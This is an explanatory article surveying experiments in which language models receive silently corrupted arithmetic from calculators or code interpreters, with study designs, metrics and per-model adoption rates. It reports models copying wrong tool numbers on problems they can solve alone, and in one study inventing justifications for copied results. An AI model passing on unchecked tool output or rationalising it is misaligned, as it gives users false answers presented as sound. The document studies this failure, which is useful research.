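# Broken-calculator experiments: do language models trust wrong arithmetic from their tools?

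## What is a broken-calculator experiment, and why use arithmetic?

A broken-calculator experiment tests how much a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, like the ones behind ChatGPT) trusts its tools. Researchers alter a calculator, or a program that runs computer code, so that it returns wrong numbers, and then give it to the model. The wrong numbers appear in the usual format with no error message, and the model could often have solved the problem without the tool. The researchers then check whether the model gives the tool's wrong number as its final answer.

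Models now do much of their work through outside programs, so the question has some practical importance. Existing tests of tool use mostly check whether a model picks the right program and calls it properly. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that the designers of those tests largely assume the program's output is correct.

### How a model uses a calculator

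A language model only reads and writes text, so it relies on other software to run a calculator. A developer puts a description of the calculator into the text that the model reads before the user's question. To request a calculation, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software detects the request, runs the calculator and adds the output to the model's context, meaning all the text the model can read at that point. The model then continues writing, and may answer or make another call.

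In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the tool is a code interpreter called python_executor, and a typical question is the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, rounded to three decimal places. The model writes a line of Python, the software runs it, and a working interpreter returns a number that rounds to 7.047. The model then states its final answer. It doesn't have to use the number it received. It can redo the calculation in its own text, call the tool again with different code, or ignore the output.

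### One sum, three wrong answers

The simplest example comes from *Tools Fail*, an early study in which Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) asked models from that year for the answer to (2 + 3) * 5. Under the question, the prompt shows what looks like a short calculator session, with the expression on one line and the result below it. A working calculator gives 25, but the broken one gives 21 (one digit replaced), 205 (an extra digit inserted) or -25 (the sign flipped). The model has to write a short "thought" and then an answer.

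In this design, the researchers paste the calculator's output into the prompt, so the model never makes a tool call. The models that Yang and colleagues tested write the code themselves and receive an altered result from it. This difference matters when comparing the two studies.

Most people would catch all three wrong answers. Adding and multiplying positive numbers cannot produce -25, 205 is far too big for five fives, and 21 is about the right size but is not a multiple of five. None of these checks requires the exact answer. Sun and colleagues make the same point with 120 times 131, where someone who has not worked it out still expects a number around 10,000 that ends in zero. A model can therefore catch a broken calculator's error either by doing the calculation itself or by noticing that the answer looks wrong.

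### Silent errors and other failures

A silent error is a wrong tool output in the normal format, with no error message. Tools can also fail in other ways, which require different remedies.

Suppose the model needs to compute 15 times 58 and writes "15 x 58", with a letter x where Python needs an asterisk. Python returns an error message, and the model can correct the code and try again. Sun and colleagues use this case to show how much easier an error is to handle when a message identifies both the problem and its cause. Yang and colleagues' software corrupts only the output of successful runs, so if the model's code crashes, the model still gets the genuine error message. This may make clean-looking output seem more trustworthy, because the same tool reports real errors.

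Suppose the model types "15 * 85" by mistake. The calculator correctly returns 1,275, but the user needed 870. No error message appears here either, so the output alone doesn't show whether the model mistyped or the calculator is broken. The model can fix its own mistake by correcting the input. If the calculator is broken, the input is already right, so the model has to work out the answer itself or find another way to compute it.

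Sun and colleagues put this into a general scheme. A tool's output is accurate only if three conditions hold:

- the input to the tool is accurate;
- the context (task details, documentation, earlier feedback) is correct and sufficient;
- the tool itself works correctly.

They also allow for harmless errors. If *o* is the actual output, *o*\* the ideal output and *d* the distance between them, the output is good enough when *d*(*o*, *o*\*) < ε, where ε is the distance at which errors start to harm the task. A household robot can still fetch a tomato if its vision system mislabels the bread. In arithmetic, almost any error matters. In the study by Yang and colleagues, an answer must be within 0.0005 of the true one after rounding.

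A broken-calculator experiment aims to keep the input and context intact and break only the tool. This is contrived, because real calculators hardly ever get sums wrong. In their catalogue of realistic tool failures, Sun and colleagues list "NA" for faults in the calculator or code interpreter itself. Other tools fail more often: search engines return irrelevant pages, and speech recognisers transcribe words incorrectly. Researchers use the broken calculator as a stand-in for tools that do fail silently, and accept that it is artificial because it gives them much tighter control.

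### What arithmetic makes possible

With arithmetic, the experimenter always knows the correct answer. Yang and colleagues computed their correct answers with 50-digit precision before rounding, then used a simple program to compare each final answer with the true number and the corrupted ones. The same study also corrupted web searches and document summaries, which required a second language model to judge the first one's responses. That judge agreed with human labels in 98.5% of 200 audited search answers and 94.4% of 126 summaries.

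Facts about the world also change, which makes experiments with search results harder to interpret. If a search result names a new German chancellor, a model trained a year earlier has a decent reason to believe it over its own memory. The value of (2 + 3) * 5 doesn't change, so a model that prefers the tool's number can't be deferring to more recent information, though it may have other reasons, such as doubting its own arithmetic. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), a study of how models go wrong on multiplication, describes arithmetic as an "easy, verifiable, controlled task" for much the same reasons.

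A numerical error also has a measurable size, unlike a wrong name. The answer 21 is 16% too low, while 205 is more than eight times the true value. An experimenter can vary the size of the error and look for the point at which models start to flag it.

The biggest advantage of using arithmetic is probably that researchers can give a model the same problem with and without the tool. This shows whether the model could get the right answer on its own.

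### The four measures

Four quantities come up throughout this literature, although not every study reports all of them.

- The **no-tool baseline** is the model's accuracy on the same problems when it must solve them itself.
- The **correct-tool control** is the same task and prompt with a calculator that returns right answers.
- The **adoption rate** is the share of runs with a broken tool in which the model's final answer is a corrupted number.
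- The **override rate** is the adoption rate counted only on problems the model answers correctly without a tool. Yang and colleagues require at least two correct answers in three unaided attempts.

The ten problems below are invented, and show how these numbers can come apart.

| Problem | True answer | Correct unaided? | Broken calculator returns | Model's final answer | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
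| 7 + 8 | 15 | yes | 18 | 15 | no |
| 46 − 19 | 27 | yes | 24 | 27 | no |
| 12 × 11 | 132 | yes | 145 | 132 | no |
| 38 + 77 | 115 | yes | 104 | 115 | no |
| 90 ÷ 6 | 15 | yes | 17 | 17 | yes |
| 25 × 16 | 400 | yes | 440 | 440 | yes |
| 347 × 86 | 29,842 | no | 26,858 | 26,858 | yes |
| 918 × 473 | 434,214 | no | 477,635 | 477,635 | yes |
| 6.3 to the power 5 | 9,924.365 | no | 8,931.929 | 8,931.929 | yes |
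| 2,759 × 64 | 176,576 | no | 194,234 | 176,476 | no |

The no-tool baseline here is 60%. The model adopts five of the ten corrupted numbers, so the adoption rate is 50%. Only two of those five are on the six problems it can solve alone, so the override rate is 33%. Accuracy with the broken calculator is 40%. Accuracy and adoption add up to 90% rather than 100% because in the last row the model rejects the calculator's answer but makes its own error. If a study reports only accuracy, readers can't distinguish that error from a copied number.

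The override rate reflects worse on a model than the adoption rate, because a model that copies 440 for 25 × 16 is giving up a correct answer it already had. Copying a wrong value for 918 × 473 is understandable if the model can't check it. The override rate can also be higher than the adoption rate. On multiplication with moderately wrong outputs, Yang and colleagues found an adoption rate of 54.7% for the model Qwen3-30B and an override rate of 95.2%, so it copied the wrong output on almost all the problems it could do by itself. The override rate counts only problems the model solved unaided, which may be few, so a single result like this should be read with some caution.

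The correct-tool control keeps researchers from blaming the broken calculator for errors that would have happened anyway. In the control that Yang and colleagues ran on six models, accuracy averaged 99.8%, so other causes could explain very few errors. The 2024 models that Sun and colleagues tested were less accurate. With the right answer printed in the prompt, Command-R scored 86.3%, and the other four models scored between 93.7% and 98.7%.

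There is also some disagreement about what "without a tool" should mean. The usual method is a separate prompt that never mentions a calculator. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, object that this changes the instructions as well as the evidence, so either could explain a difference in scores. They keep the prompt and the available actions fixed and have the tool return no useful information. In a small pilot on 100 school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.0% with a working calculator and 52.0% with this empty feedback. They argue that 52.0% is the right baseline for a broken calculator, because a model that scores lower would have done better with empty feedback. This comparison is cleaner but answers a slightly different question. A model that keeps calling a useless tool may do worse than one that was never offered a tool, so the 52.0% may understate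 what the model could do unaided.

### How well models calculate on their own in 2026

These experiments matter most if the models can do the arithmetic themselves. On the 300 problems that Yang and colleagues set, 14 models averaged 85.3% without a tool, ranging from 65.6% for Qwen3-30B to 94.0% for Gemini-3.7-flash. The problems include nontrivial calculations, such as logarithms, powers and products of numbers with three decimal places.

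Models are less reliable at adding longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models add pairs of random numbers from one to 100 digits long, with 100 problems at each length, and told them to write just the answer. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made errors noticeably often by 20 digits. The models mostly erred by misaligning the two numbers, offsetting one by a few digits, or by missing or inventing a carry in a column that summed to exactly 10 or 9. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better. Its remaining errors came from skipping the tool or miscopying its answer, so even a working calculator does not guarantee a correct result.

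Models fail sooner at multiplication. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested models from the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI families and measured each problem's difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Above 100, accuracy was often close to zero. When tested only on reading the numbers, whether as text, image or audio, the models were right more than 99% of the time, so the difficulty is in computing the answer.

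How much working a model can write out seems to explain part of the gap between these results and the 85.3% average. Yang and colleagues let models write up to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, enough for extensive long multiplication. Qwen3-235B scored 68.8% in its ordinary version and 91.1% in its "thinking" version, which its developers trained to reason at length before answering. Bolton and colleagues allowed only ten tokens, little more than the answer needs. Their five small open models got between 25.0% and 60.8% of 16,991 multiplications right, and one of them, Gemma-4-E2B, fell from 40% on two-digit pairs to 0.8% on three-digit by four-digit ones. Because a model's accuracy depends on the problems and the room for working, a no-tool baseline is only informative if both are similar to those in the broken-calculator test, with the problems themselves being the same.

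A model that gets a multiplication wrong may still be able to estimate the answer. When Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong in the tests by Bolton and colleagues, its answer was off by 1.1% on average. An estimate that close should be enough to reject a calculator result that is ten times too large.

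## How do researchers break the calculator?

The three main studies corrupt the arithmetic at different points. Sun and colleagues put a wrong answer in the prompt. Yang and colleagues let the model run real Python code, then alter the output numbers before the model sees them. Zhang and colleagues corrupt a calculator that the model uses several times while solving a word problem. These choices determine what the model could have done about the fault, and therefore how much we can conclude from a wrong final answer.

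### A wrong answer in the prompt

Sun and colleagues wrote a program that generated 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). Each has three random integers and two operators, which can be addition, subtraction or multiplication. The integers lie between −20 and 20 at the easiest of three difficulty levels, between −100 and 100 at the middle one, and between −1,000 and 1,000 at the hardest, where an answer can come close to a billion.

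The researchers altered correct answers, as in the (2 + 3) * 5 example, by replacing a digit, inserting or removing digits, or flipping the sign. Inserting or removing digits multiplied the size of the answer by between 0.01 and 1,000. They gave the models the altered number with the instruction "Refer to the tool output below". They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini-1.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

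The researchers measured how well the models did without a calculator using three prompts: the bare question, a request to reason step by step, and the same request with five worked examples. They then compared the broken-calculator score with the best of the three. GPT-4 got 64.0% right on the bare question, 89.7% with reasoning and examples, and 76.0% with the broken calculator, so a comparison with the bare question would have suggested that a broken calculator helps. GPT-4 probably beat its bare-question score because the broken-calculator prompt also asks for reasoning, which helps it more than the wrong number hurts it.

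The study mainly measures accuracy, so its figures don't separate copied numbers from the models' own mistakes. However, the researchers report that the models tended to copy the calculator's output and make up a justification for it.

### A Python interpreter with altered output

Yang and colleagues use simpler problems with messier numbers. Each of their 300 problems is a single operation, with 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, modulo (the remainder after a division), logarithms and powers. For the first three, the numbers have up to three decimal places, range from 0.001 to 1,000 in size, and are equally likely to be positive or negative. Modulo and logarithm problems use only positive numbers from the same range, and powers use positive numbers up to 10. All the answers are between 0.001 and a billion in size.

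The interpreter runs the model's code as normal, but before the output reaches the model, the researchers' software multiplies every number in it by a factor. If the interpreter printed *o*, the model receives *o*′, where

- *o*′ = *s* × *o* × *r* if the error makes the number larger;
- *o*′ = *s* × *o* ÷ *r* if the error makes it smaller;
- *r* = 1 + *p*/100.

Here *p* sets the size of the error, and *s* is either +1, which keeps the sign, or −1, which flips it.

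For example, the correct answer to 120 × 131 is 15,720. If *p* is 25, then *r* is 1.25, and the model receives 19,650 or 12,576, or the negative of either. If *p* is 1,000, *r* is 11 and the numbers are much further off.

| Error | *p* = 25, sign kept | *p* = 25, sign flipped | *p* = 1,000, sign kept | *p* = 1,000, sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by *r* | 19,650 | −19,650 | 172,920 | −172,920 |
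| Divide by *r* | 12,576 | −12,576 | 1,429.091 | −1,429.091 |

In the small-error condition, *p* is a random number from 1 to 100, so the corrupted number is between half and double the true size. In the large-error condition, *p* runs from 101 to 10,000, and the number is too large or too small by a factor of 2 to 101. The researchers draw *p* on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. Half the small errors therefore have a *p* below 10, and a typical large error multiplies or divides the answer by about 11.

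The name "small-error" is a bit misleading, because the calculator's answer also has its sign flipped on half the problems in both conditions. The researchers assign each combination of direction and sign to exactly 75 problems. The small-error condition therefore includes −19,650, even though the sign alone shows that this answer is wrong. An average over this condition mixes subtle errors with obvious ones, so the results for the two signs are worth reading separately.

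The researchers generated the problems and factors once and used the same ones for all 14 models. Each model attempted every problem three times without a tool, three times with small errors and three times with large ones, for a total of 2,700 runs per model and 37,800 in all. A model could call the interpreter up to 50 times per run, after which the software disabled the tool and prompted the model for a final answer. The correct-tool control used only six of the models, with one run per problem.

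### How a program grades the answers

Yang and colleagues ask the model to end with a line that starts "FINAL ANSWER". Their grading program reads the number on that line, or the last number anywhere in the output if the line is missing or unreadable. It then assigns one of four labels:

- **correct**, if the number is within 0.0005 of the true answer after rounding;
- **adopted**, if it matches the corrupted version of the true answer, or any other corrupted number that the tool returned during the run;
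- **neither**, if it is some other number;
- **parse failure**, if the program finds no number at all.

The second label covers more than one corrupted value because models sometimes print intermediate results, which are corrupted too. The researchers also drew a new *p* whenever the corrupted value would have rounded to the correct answer, because the program couldn't have distinguished copying that value from solving the problem correctly.

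Runs that produced no usable answer count as non-adoptions. The 25,200 runs with a broken tool included 237 parse failures and 26 failed connections to the models' servers. That's about 1%, too few to change the averages much.

The adoption rate is calculated over all scheduled runs, so a model can lower its rate by never calling the tool. In a separate collection with a working interpreter, GPT-OSS-20B received no tool output on 52 of 300 problems. If it skips the tool about as often when the interpreter is broken, its adoption rate understates how often it copies a wrong number it has seen.

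The rules also miss answers that correct only part of the tool's error. If the tool returns −19,650 for 120 × 131 and the model corrects only the sign, answering 19,650, the program will normally label the answer "neither", even though the size of the number came from the tool. Because half the problems have a flipped sign, the adoption rate probably understates the tool's influence somewhat.

The last problem has the opposite effect. The program grades the stored output, which may not contain an answer addressed to the user. It counted 87 adoptions for the model Muse-Glimmer-30B, but in 50 of these the researchers could find no separate final answer. This makes the figure for that model less certain, though it barely affects the averages because 87 is a small share of Muse's 1,800 broken-tool runs.

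### A calculator inside a fixed loop

Zhang and colleagues mostly study search tools, and their calculator pilot covers only one model. The pilot's word problems come from GSM8K, a widely used collection. The model repeatedly makes a calculation, reads the result and selects its next step until it gives an answer.

Besides the empty-feedback condition, the pilot has a clean condition, in which the calculator works, and a corrupted one, in which it returns wrong numbers. All three use the same prompt, available actions, loop, and text-generation settings.

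The software shifts whole-number results by roughly 10%, and by at least 1. It shifts decimal results by at least 0.5. With an upward shift, 120 × 131 would return about 17,292 instead of 15,720. The minimum shifts make errors on small numbers relatively large. A result of 4 is off by at least 25%, and a result of 0.2 by at least 250%. The software also stores each wrong result, so a model that enters the same expression again gets the same wrong number.

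Errors can build up across the steps of a word problem, which can't happen in a single operation. Suppose a farmer fills 24 crates with 30 apples each and sells 150 apples, and the model must work out how many are left. It computes 24 × 30, and the calculator returns 792 instead of 720. The model then subtracts 150, which should give 642, but the calculator returns 706. The correct answer is 570, so two 10% errors have produced a 24% error. If the model had caught only the second error, it would have answered 642, a wrong answer that the calculator never returned.

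For this reason, "copying" is hard to define in a problem with several steps, and Zhang and colleagues score only whether the final number is exactly right. They can measure how much a broken calculator lowers accuracy, but not how many of the wrong answers are corrupted numbers that the model passed on unchanged.

In an extra experiment, Yang and colleagues measured an adoption rate on word problems. They gave seven models 871 problems from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with harder numbers. If a model puts the whole calculation into one Python script, the software scales only the numbers that the script prints and can compare the final answer with them. They used the small-error range without sign flips and removed 29 problems on which rounding would have hidden the corruption. This time they counted only runs in which the model called the tool at least once, so skipping the tool no longer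 lowered the rate.

### Pasted output against a real call

Pasting ensures that every model sees the same wrong number and that none can skip it. The expression printed above the number is correct, so the model cannot have caused the error by mistyping. Pasting also takes few resources and works with models that cannot call tools.

The drawback is that the model has no calculator. It can't rerun the expression or try another one, so it can only correct a wrong result by working out the answer in its own text. It is also unclear whether the model treats the number as a tool's result. The researchers label it as calculator output, but it arrives as part of the user's message, and the model did nothing to obtain it.

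Yang and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. They gave six models the corrupted numbers in the prompt instead, either as a statement from the user or under the heading "Context". Adoption fell from 40.2% with a real tool call to below 4% in both versions. This suggests that experiments with pasted numbers can give a poor idea of how a model treats its own tools.

The location of the number may not explain the whole difference, though. As the researchers acknowledge, the versions also differ in whether the model has a tool and in how many turns the exchange takes. Sun and colleagues also did not necessarily underestimate how much models trust tools. Their prompt presents the number as a calculator's output and instructs the model to refer to it, whereas a user's statement is easy to treat as a claim to check. The 2024 models were also much weaker at arithmetic. A fair comparison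 would run the same current models on the same problems with both designs and the same instructions.

### What the prompt asks for

All of these experiments encourage the model to use the tool to some extent. Yang and colleagues write "Use the tool to solve the problem" in the tool conditions and "Solve the problem yourself" in the no-tool condition. Their web-search prompt only mentions that a search tool is available. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) give the strongest instruction. In *When Tools Lie*, a smaller experiment on 31 problems with two Claude models, they tell the model to compute with tools "rather than doing arithmetic or algebra by hand".

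A model that repeats the tool's number may therefore be following instructions. This seems a reasonable defence when the model copies 19,650 for 120 × 131, but a weaker one when it copies −19,650, since a prompt can tell a model to use a calculator without telling it to report an impossible result. None of the prompts quoted here requires the model to give the tool's output as its final answer.

The instructions also affect what the override rate means. Yang and colleagues use separate runs, in which they tell the model to work alone, to establish that it can solve a problem. In the run with the broken tool, the prompt tells the model to use Python, so it may never have attempted the calculation itself. An override therefore shows that the model could have found the right answer, but not that it did so in that run and then dropped it. Researchers have to read the model's reasoning to find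 out whether that happened.

### Faults that last and faults that pass

In the protocols of Yang et al. and Zhang et al., repeating a calculation returns the same wrong number, so the most obvious way to check the result appears to confirm the error.

The scaling method uses the same factor for the whole problem, so computing the answer a different way gives the same wrong result. For example, a model checking 19,650 might split the product into 131 × 100 and 131 × 20 and have Python print the sum, but it would get 19,650 again. This agreement is no evidence that the answer is right, because both calculations go through the same faulty output, though it might well convince a careful person.

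Other researchers use temporary faults. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi corrupt at most one tool call in each trial, usually the first. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had to evaluate 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3 and received 88/5. It worked out that the answer should be 16, repeated the identical call and got the correct result. A model that routinely repeated its calls would have recovered just as well. Of 55 trials in which the researchers made the model reconsider a corrupted solution, 11 included an identical repeat, and they note that some of the recovery may come from retrying rather than from noticing an error. They also say that a lasting fault would be harder to recover from.

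They also treat unused tools differently. They assigned a corruption to 248 trials but excluded the 27 in which the model never called the affected tool. Yang and colleagues' main experiment counts such trials in the model's favour, so the two studies' rates are not comparable without adjusting for this.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), models solve GSM8K problems with a calculator, and each call has a 15% chance of returning a corrupted result. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one in a problem with *n* calls is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, or about 48% for four calls. A model that makes more calls therefore tends to get more corrupted results, even if the extra calls are to check its work. Checking still has some value because a repeated call usually returns the right number. This setup is probably closer to an unreliable network service than to a broken calculator.

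The best kind of fault depends on the research question. A lasting fault shows whether the model will rely on its own arithmetic when the tool is no help. If the fault is temporary, the model can also succeed by retrying the tool, which is a useful but different habit.

### Could a model test the calculator?

A person who distrusts a calculator can test it by entering 2 + 2. The table below shows what a model would see if it tried something similar. The results are inferred from the published protocols, since the researchers didn't run these tests. The table assumes a factor of 1.25 for the scaled interpreter, an upward shift of 10% for the calculator, and a temporary fault that has already affected the first call.

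| The model's second call | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 120 × 131 | 19,650 again | 17,292 again | 15,720 |
| Compute 131 × 100 + 131 × 20 | 19,650 again | about 17,292 | 15,720 |
| Compute 2 + 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Enter 100 | 125 | about 110 | 100 |

Either of the last two checks would expose both lasting faults immediately. In the pasted-output design, the model can't run these checks because it has no calculator to call.

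With the scaled interpreter, a model could correct for the fault as well as detect it. If it prints the number 1 and gets 1.25, it can divide 19,650 by that factor to recover 15,720. It could also avoid printing numbers, because the software corrupts only what the code prints and the calculation inside Python remains correct. A model that has worked out 15,720 by itself can have Python check whether 120 × 131 equals 15,720, and the output will be "True", which contains no number to scale. Some models might notice the fault by accident when they print a labelled result. The line "120 * 131 = 15720" would come back as "150 * 163.75 = 19650", with wrong numbers on both sides of the equals sign.

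This makes the broken interpreter easier to detect than it first appears, because the model has up to 50 calls and a single one is enough to show that something is wrong. It also limits how far the results extend to other faults. A calculator that failed only on logarithms or large numbers would still return 4 for 2 + 2, so running this test would leave a model overconfident in the tool.

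## How often do models copy the wrong number?

In 2024, Sun and colleagues reported that when a calculator gave a wrong number, accuracy fell by up to 47 points below a model's best score without a tool. That was the drop for Command-R, but an appendix to the same paper shows GPT-3.5 falling by 62.6 points.

| Model (2024) | Best score without a tool | Score with broken calculator | Change in points | Highest possible adoption rate |
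|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 22.7% | −62.6 | 77.3% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 16.0% | −47.3 | 84.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 56.7% | −20.6 | 43.3% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 76.0% | −13.7 | 24.0% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 83.7% | −6.6 | 16.3% |

The researchers saw models copying the wrong output, but these accuracy figures don't show how often. A copied number is always wrong in this experiment, so a model can't have copied more often than it was wrong, and the last column gives that upper limit. Gemini-1.5 copied on at most one problem in six. The limit is of little use for Command-R, which got more than a third of the problems wrong even with its best no-tool prompt, so many of its wrong answers with the broken calculator were probably its own mistakes rather than copies.

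### Fourteen models with a broken interpreter

Yang and colleagues directly counted how often 14 models gave a corrupted number as their final answer. On average, the models did so in 35.5% of runs with small errors and 24.5% of runs with large errors, for a total of 7,570 copied answers in 25,200 runs. The same models averaged 85.3% on these problems without a tool.

| Model | No-tool baseline | Adoption, small errors | Adoption, large errors | Override, small errors | Override, large errors |
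|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 91.1% | 19.2% | 9.8% | 17.0% | 8.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 83.4% | 20.4% | 5.8% | 14.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 77.0% | 21.0% | 6.6% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 87.3% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 20.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 37.9% | 20.4% | 34.0% | 18.8% |
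| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 87.6% | 39.4% | 30.9% | 37.0% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 37.6% | 42.8% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 40.1% | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 52.2% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.2% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 52.3% | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 54.7% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
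| **Average** | **85.3%** | **35.5%** | **24.5%** | **33.5%** | **22.7%** |

Few of the 14 models were close to the average. With small errors, six copied the wrong number in fewer than a quarter of runs, six did so in roughly half or more, and only two, both Qwen models, fell in between. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 32.3% to 39.0% for the average, but it accounts for the choice of problems, not the choice of models. A different set of 14 could easily have produced a much higher or lower average.

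Muse-Glimmer-30B copied the wrong number least often when the errors were small. Over both conditions, Gemini-3.7-flash copied fewer wrong answers, 81 to Muse's 87. That gap is small and Muse's count is less certain, so their order doesn't mean much.

Skill at arithmetic doesn't explain why some models copy the wrong number more often than others. Four models scored between 93.0% and 94.0% without a tool. Two of them, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemini-3.7-flash, copied the least of all the models. Of the other two, GPT-5.4-mini copied in nearly half of its small-error runs, and GPT-5.4-nano copied in more than any other model.

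### Copying on problems the model can solve

GPT-5.4-nano is the clearest case, copying the wrong number in 544 of its 900 runs with small errors. Without a tool, it gets 6.4% of answers wrong, or about 58 in 900. Even if it had copied the wrong number in all 58 of those runs, nearly 490 copies would still be on problems it usually gets right. The override rate, which measures such copying directly, is 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano.

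Even a working interpreter helps the model only a little, raising its score by about six points to 99.7%. With the broken one, the model copied a wrong number in 60.4% of runs, so it can't have scored above 39.6%. That is at least 54 points below its score without a tool.

Across all 14 models, the override rate averaged 33.5% with small errors and 22.7% with large ones, about two points below the adoption rates. When a model solves nine problems in ten, the two rates have to be close because they cover almost the same problems. The small gap therefore doesn't show that models copy just as readily whether or not they can do the problem.

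Models with lower baselines show more clearly whether a model's own ability affects how often it copies. Qwen3-30B got 65.6% right alone, and its adoption and override rates with small errors are both 52.2%, so its own ability seems to have made no difference. Gemma-4-12B got 77.0% right alone and had an adoption rate of 21.0% but an override rate of only 14.9%, so it must have copied on around 40% of the problems it couldn't reliably solve. Relying on the tool mainly where its own arithmetic fails is sensible, even though the tool was broken in this case.

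A model that rejects the wrong number must still find the right one. In a side experiment on 100 of the problems, again with small errors, Yang and colleagues tried to change models' internal activity. Before they did so, Gemma-4-31B copied a corrupted number on 28 problems, gave the correct answer on 17, and gave some other wrong number on the remaining 55. GPT-OSS-20B copied a corrupted number on 46, gave the correct answer on 28, and failed to produce a gradable answer on 23.

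These runs allowed only 300 tokens per turn, which leaves little room for long multiplication. Models would probably do better under the main experiment's limits. Some of Gemma's 55 other answers may also be corrupted numbers with only the sign corrected. Still, a low adoption rate clearly doesn't mean high accuracy.

### Word problems and tasks with two tools

The GSM-Hard word problems are closer to ordinary use of a code interpreter than single operations such as one logarithm, because the model has to work out the calculation from a short story before it can run any code. Across seven models, adoption averaged 21.5% and the override rate 21.4%, against a no-tool baseline of 72.3%. Adoption again varied widely, from 1.7% for Gemma-4-12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

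The right comparison for word problems is the 56.3% adoption rate across all 14 models on single-operation problems with the sign kept. The main experiment's 35.5% also includes flipped signs, which are easier to catch and don't appear in the word problems, so using it would make the gap look much smaller. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 73.1% on single operations to 36.4% on word problems, and Gemma-4-12B went from 40.7% to 1.7%. The rates fell even though the word-problem figures leave out runs without a tool call, which should push them up.

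Yang and colleagues don't isolate why models copy fewer wrong numbers in word problems. A story may give the model more to check against. If 24 crates of 30 apples come back as 986.4 apples, the result is clearly wrong, but a logarithm of 8.809 looks as plausible as one of 7.047. A model may also print the quantities from the question along with its answer, and could notice that those come back scaled too. School word problems also rarely need the logarithms and powers on which models copied most.

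Realistic tasks are not necessarily safe. In another test, six models had to combine two tools to solve 54 problems. For each problem, the model had to find a fact about a work of literature, match it to a value in a table, and use that value in a calculation. It got the fact from either a web search or a sub-agent (a second language model that reads a document and reports back), and did the calculation with the code interpreter. The researchers then corrupted both tools at once, adding small errors without sign flips to the interpreter's output.

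| Tools | Accuracy, both working | Accuracy, both broken | Adoption of wrong fact | Adoption of wrong calculation | Override by wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and interpreter | 98.4% | 19.8% | 62.6% | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| Sub-agent and interpreter | 98.8% | 26.2% | 49.1% | 55.0% | 52.2% |

The calculator accounts for only part of this drop in accuracy. To answer correctly, a model has to avoid both the wrong fact and the wrong calculation. With web search, it avoided the wrong fact 37.4% of the time and the wrong calculation 47.3% of the time. If those were independent, it would avoid both in about 18% of runs, which is close to the measured accuracy of 19.8%. Multiplying the rates for the sub-agent gives 23%, compared with a measured 26.2%. So the combined effect of the two errors seems to be about what their separate rates predict, and there's no sign that one wrong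 output makes the model more likely to catch the other.

That estimate is rough because the adoption rates count only runs in which the wrong output reached the model, while accuracy covers every run. GPT-OSS-20B received both wrong outputs in only 10 or 11 of its 54 runs with each pair of tools. Yang and colleagues also compared only two conditions, both tools working and both broken, so they did not directly measure the effect of the broken interpreter alone in these tasks.

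### Easy sums and awkward numbers

Yang and colleagues tested their largest models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, only on web search. Calculator results for those two come from *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, where the calculator's faults are temporary. That paper reports how often a model used a wrong result, excluding cases the software couldn't classify. On GSM8K word problems, Claude Opus 4.8 used 43 of 460 wrong results (9%) and Claude Sonnet 5 used 42 of 385 (11%). Rates ranged from 2% for nemotron-3-ultra to 63% for Llama-3.1-70B.

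Most of these rates are far below those in the main interpreter experiment, where the arithmetic is much harder. In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 carried on with 6. The faults still lowered accuracy. Opus got 94.6% of final answers right when a problem's first calculator call was correct, and 88.0% when it was corrupted. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy dropped from 77.4% to 23.6%.

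The same researchers then gave the calculator to five open models for chemistry questions involving molecular energies, such as −46.2465 electronvolts. The models used 63.1% of the wrong results, compared with 10.8% on the word problems, and never repeated a corrupted calculation. The size of the increase isn't reliable because the errors also differed. They were mostly one or two units on the word problems and a 5% shift on the energies. The researchers claim only the direction of the effect.

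They attribute it to numbers that a model can't recompute without a tool, but GPT-OSS-120B could probably have checked a good share of the chemistry calculations. It used all 62 of the wrong chemistry results, yet it solves 89.3% of Yang and colleagues' problems without a tool, and many of those problems involve numbers about as awkward.

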